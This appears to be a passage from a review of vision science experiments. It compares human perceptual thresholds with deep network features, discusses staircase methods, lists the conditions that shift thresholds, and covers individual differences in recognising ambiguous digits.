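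The first layer of this network has 64 filters, so its Gram matrix has 64 × 64 entries, and the matrices for later layers have many more. Kamao and colleagues calculated the matrices for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used independent component analysis, a statistical method for finding combinations of entries that vary independently. They kept the three components that accounted for the most variation at each of three stages: the first layer, an intermediate stage and the last stage before the classifier. Each component could be increased or decreased, giving 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 directions.

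On each trial, the program started from a reference photograph and used 50 steps of gradient descent to change one component by a chosen amount while keeping the others fixed. An ABX experiment allows only two or three seconds for this computation. Participants did the ABX task with the original and altered pictures, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds. The pictures were 4 degrees wide and appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees from the centre of gaze. Eight people completed 25 trials for each of the 54 combinations of direction and distance, or 1,350 trials per person over two days.

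The program set the size of the change using a *staircase*. After two correct answers in a row, it made the change one step smaller, and after any error, one step larger. For the first layer, a step was 10 units, so two correct answers would reduce a change of 60 to 50, and a mistake would then return it to 60. If a person is right with probability p, the chance of two correct answers in a row is p². The staircase is as likely to go down as up when p² = 0.5, so it settles around the size at which people are right 70.7% of the time.

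After the experiment, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating the size of the change to the percentage of correct answers, and took the size at 70.7% correct as the threshold. With only 25 trials, a percentage near that level has a standard error of about 9 points, so a single threshold is a rough estimate. They averaged the thresholds over the six directions at each stage, so each person's average is based on 150 trials.

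They call the result a boundary of the person's metamers. But someone who is right 71% of the time can tell the pictures apart on some trials. Under a stricter standard, where pictures count as metamers only if the person does no better than chance at telling them apart, the metamers lie inside this boundary.

### From a threshold to agreement

One unit in the table is one standard deviation of a component across the 1,000 photographs.

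| Stage of the network | Threshold at 4 degrees | At 8 degrees | At 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Intermediate stage | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Last stage before the classifier | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.191 |

The first-layer thresholds are very high. Among 1,000 values with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, none can be larger than √999, about 32. The reference photographs had values near zero, so a change of 51 moves a picture outside the range of the photographs that defined the scale.

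Standard deviations may not be comparable between stages, because the components account for very different shares of the variation at each. Kamao and colleagues therefore also compared the pictures at threshold with their originals, using the contrast of the pixel differences and three measures of image similarity. On all four measures, the pictures made with first-layer features differed most from the originals, so people do seem to be less sensitive to changes in those features.

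Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early features agree less well with human vision than its later ones do. They reason that even a slight step along one of these directions changes the network's response, so the picture is no longer a metamer for the network. If people notice the change only after a much larger step, they treat a wider range of pictures along that direction as the same than the network does.

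This inference can fail, because a threshold depends on noise as well as on what a system registers. Suppose an image consists of three numbers, and a network and a person both register the first two and ignore the third, so they have the same metamers. If the person's response to the second number is ten times as noisy as their response to the first, the second number must change ten times as much before they notice. By Kamao and colleagues' rule, the network would agree poorly with the person on the second number, even though both register it.

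A low threshold can mislead in the opposite way. A second person who registers all three numbers precisely would have low thresholds for the first two and appear to agree closely with the network, but would also see changes in the third number, which the network ignores. MAME moves only along directions the network responds to, so it can show whether people notice those changes too, but not whether they notice changes the network ignores. The metamer test checks for that.

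This difference helps reconcile the result with the metamer experiments, in which early stages did best because they discard little. Those stages can still respond to fine patterns that people barely see. The eigen-distortion experiments are harder to reconcile with MAME, because in them the early layers of VGG16 predicted the visibility of distortions better than the deeper layers did. VGG16 had ordinary training, and the experimenters compared people's thresholds in directions chosen for each photograph.

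Fine detail may explain much of the MAME result. Kamao and colleagues note that the network's first-layer filters cover only 7 by 7 pixels and lack broad patterns. Gradient descent could therefore change first-layer components by adding fine texture, which is hard to see away from the centre of gaze. Consistent with this, first-layer thresholds rose by 40% between 4 and 12 degrees from the centre of gaze, while last-stage thresholds rose by only 13%. The experiment did not test the centre of gaze itself, where fine texture would be easier to see.

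Although the network's metamers do not determine a person's boundary, its features still determine the 18 directions tested, and people may ignore changes in many others. Each threshold also does not describe the surroundings of a single picture, because the references came from 614 photographs to keep participants from memorising them. The researchers acknowledge that human sensitivity to early features may depend more on the particular image than their method allows for.

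### Conditions that move a threshold

A threshold belongs to a person doing a particular task under particular conditions. Even the percentage correct that defines it varies between experiments. Suppose a person sees the difference on a share of trials and guesses on the rest. If guesses are right with probability g and the person is right with probability p overall, the share is

(p − g)/(1 − g).

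| Experiment | Possible answers | Correct by guessing | Correct at threshold | Share of trials on which the difference is seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAME | 2 | 50% | 70.7% | 41% |
| Eigen-distortions | 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Colours of equal luminance | 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Colours in virtual reality | 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 50% |

The last row comes from *Color discrimination in action* (2026). Three of the thresholds are equivalent on this simple account, although their percentages differ, and MAME's is a little more lenient. The conversion is only approximate because it assumes that observers either see a difference or miss it completely, which isn't true of real observers.

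Lapses of attention also raise thresholds. If someone in an ABX task answers at random on 10% of trials, they must be right on 73% of the others to reach 70.7% overall. In a staircase of 25 trials, a single careless error makes the next picture easier than it should be. Hong and colleagues included some obvious colour differences as catch trials.

Exposure time can change a threshold without changing which differences are available to the visual system. In the pooling experiments, longer exposures tended to raise α, the ceiling on performance, but left the critical scaling about the same. If the critical scaling is 0.06 and the threshold is defined as the scaling at which d′ reaches 1, the threshold is 0.085 when α = 2 and 0.069 when α = 4. An experimenter who measured only that threshold might conclude that the viewer's averaging windows had shrunk. Object naming can be less sensitive to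 exposure time, as in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment.

Where people look and how far they sit from the screen matter most for fine patterns and peripheral vision. Kamao and colleagues fixed participants' heads 70 centimetres from the screen and used an eye tracker so that trials on which the gaze wandered did not affect the staircase. If a participant had leaned in to 50 centimetres, a picture 4 degrees wide would have grown to 5.6 degrees, and one centred 12 degrees from fixation would have moved out to 16.6 degrees. Researchers have much less control online. Gaziv and colleagues made people press a button in the middle of the screen before each picture, which encouraged them to look there but could not guarantee it. They could give the size of the pictures only as about 6 degrees.

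The display limits how small a difference anyone can test. Most screens show 256 levels of each primary colour. The smallest perturbations change pixel values by less than one level on average, and rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. Hong and colleagues measured the light their screen emitted for each setting. In *Color discrimination in action*, performance rose smoothly with the colour difference, which suggests that the number of levels did not limit the results.

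Experimenters can test hundreds of people online, but they have to decide whose answers to keep. Reznik and colleagues excluded 4 of 64 people for reasons such as very fast answers, errors on obvious pictures and different answers to repeated pictures. Removing inconsistent people tends to raise measured agreement among the rest, though four exclusions can't have raised it much. In the digit experiment described below, the researchers excluded 154 of 400 people.

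Instructions can change the question that people answer. Redgrave and Czajka's survey, for example, measured how well people can find an alteration when they expect one. When people must choose between labels, some of their answers may be guesses. Reznik and colleagues let participants mark each answer as certain, hesitating or a guess. The targeted networks matched only 48.0% to 52.6% of the certain answers, so forced guesses do not explain the disagreement.

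More trials would make each measurement more precise, but they may also change the person being measured. *Color discrimination repetition distorts color representations* (2024) reports this effect in observers who did 1,100 trials over five days. Hong and colleagues spread their trials over many reference colours partly to keep people from getting unusually good at a few of them.

### Do people differ from one another?

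Most of these experiments average over people, which assumes that everyone treats roughly the same images as the same. For colour, Hong and colleagues found the same broad pattern in all eight participants, with thresholds lowest near the grey of the background and higher for more saturated colours. People differed more where thresholds were higher, and in one part of the colour plane they differed considerably in which directions of colour change were hardest to see.

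In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for individual differences in what people recognise. They used an image generator trained on real handwritten digits to make 20,000 pictures of ambiguous ones. Half the pictures made one classifier give two digits equal probability, and the other half made two classifiers confidently choose different digits. To avoid meaningless shapes, the researchers guided the generator with a network trained on a separate group of people's answers to the question "Is this image a digit?"

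People then saw the pictures one at a time, with no time limit, and chose a digit from 0 to 9. After exclusions, 246 people had given 116,715 answers, about six per picture. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. The researchers counted a picture as a full success if each of those digits also received at least a tenth of the answers. With six answers, one person choosing the second digit was enough to meet that requirement, and some of those people may have been careless. Anyone who got at least seven of ten ordinary digits right stayed in the sample, and a person who guessed on half of all trials would have about a one in four chance of passing.

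Carelessness can't explain all of the differences, because some were predictable. Training the classifiers further on everybody's answers raised their accuracy in predicting people's choices by about 20 percentage points. Training a separate copy on each person's answers added about 5 points on pictures that weren't in its training data, and predictions improved for 241 of the 246 people. Random errors would not carry over to new pictures. In a similar experiment with photographs of nine kinds of animal, individual training added about 2 points.

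The researchers then tried to make pictures that one particular person would see as, say, a 3 and another would see as a 7. They brought 18 participants into the laboratory in six groups of three and paired each person with the other two in the group. After 500 trials per person, they trained a network for each participant and used each pair's networks to make about 180 new pictures. Compared with the first round, the share of pictures on which the pair split between the two intended digits rose by about 3 percentage points. Among those splits, the share in which each person saw the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points.

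The effect is small, but the second figure is good evidence that the networks had learned something about each individual. They may have learned a habit of answering rather than a difference in perception. Two people might see an ambiguous stroke the same way, but when unsure, one might usually answer "1" and the other "7". A network trained on their answers would learn this habit, and the two people would label pictures made with it differently. Asking people how certain they were, as Reznik and colleagues did, would help to separate the two explanations, as would asking them to compare pictures without naming them.

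Wei and colleagues also sorted the 246 people into eight clusters and reported that each person's network predicted others in the same cluster better than people outside it. But they formed the clusters based on how well the networks predicted each person, so this result is close to guaranteed and doesn't establish that people fall into eight natural types.

People can draw category boundaries differently without having different invariances. Two people can disagree about whether a shape is a 3 or a 7 while both see every detail of it. Someone has an invariance of their own if they cannot tell apart two pictures that other people can. For example, people who lack a cone type confuse some colours that others can distinguish. A few colour matches are enough to reveal this because ordinary colour vision has only three dimensions.

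For photographs, MAME comes closest to the right kind of measurement because it adjusts pictures to each person's ability to tell them apart. At 4 degrees from the centre of gaze, the standard deviation between the eight participants was 20% of the average threshold for first-layer features and 13% for the last stage, and some of that is measurement error. These differences are modest, but everyone was tested along the same 18 directions, so the experiment could have detected an invariance unique to one person only if it lay along one of them.
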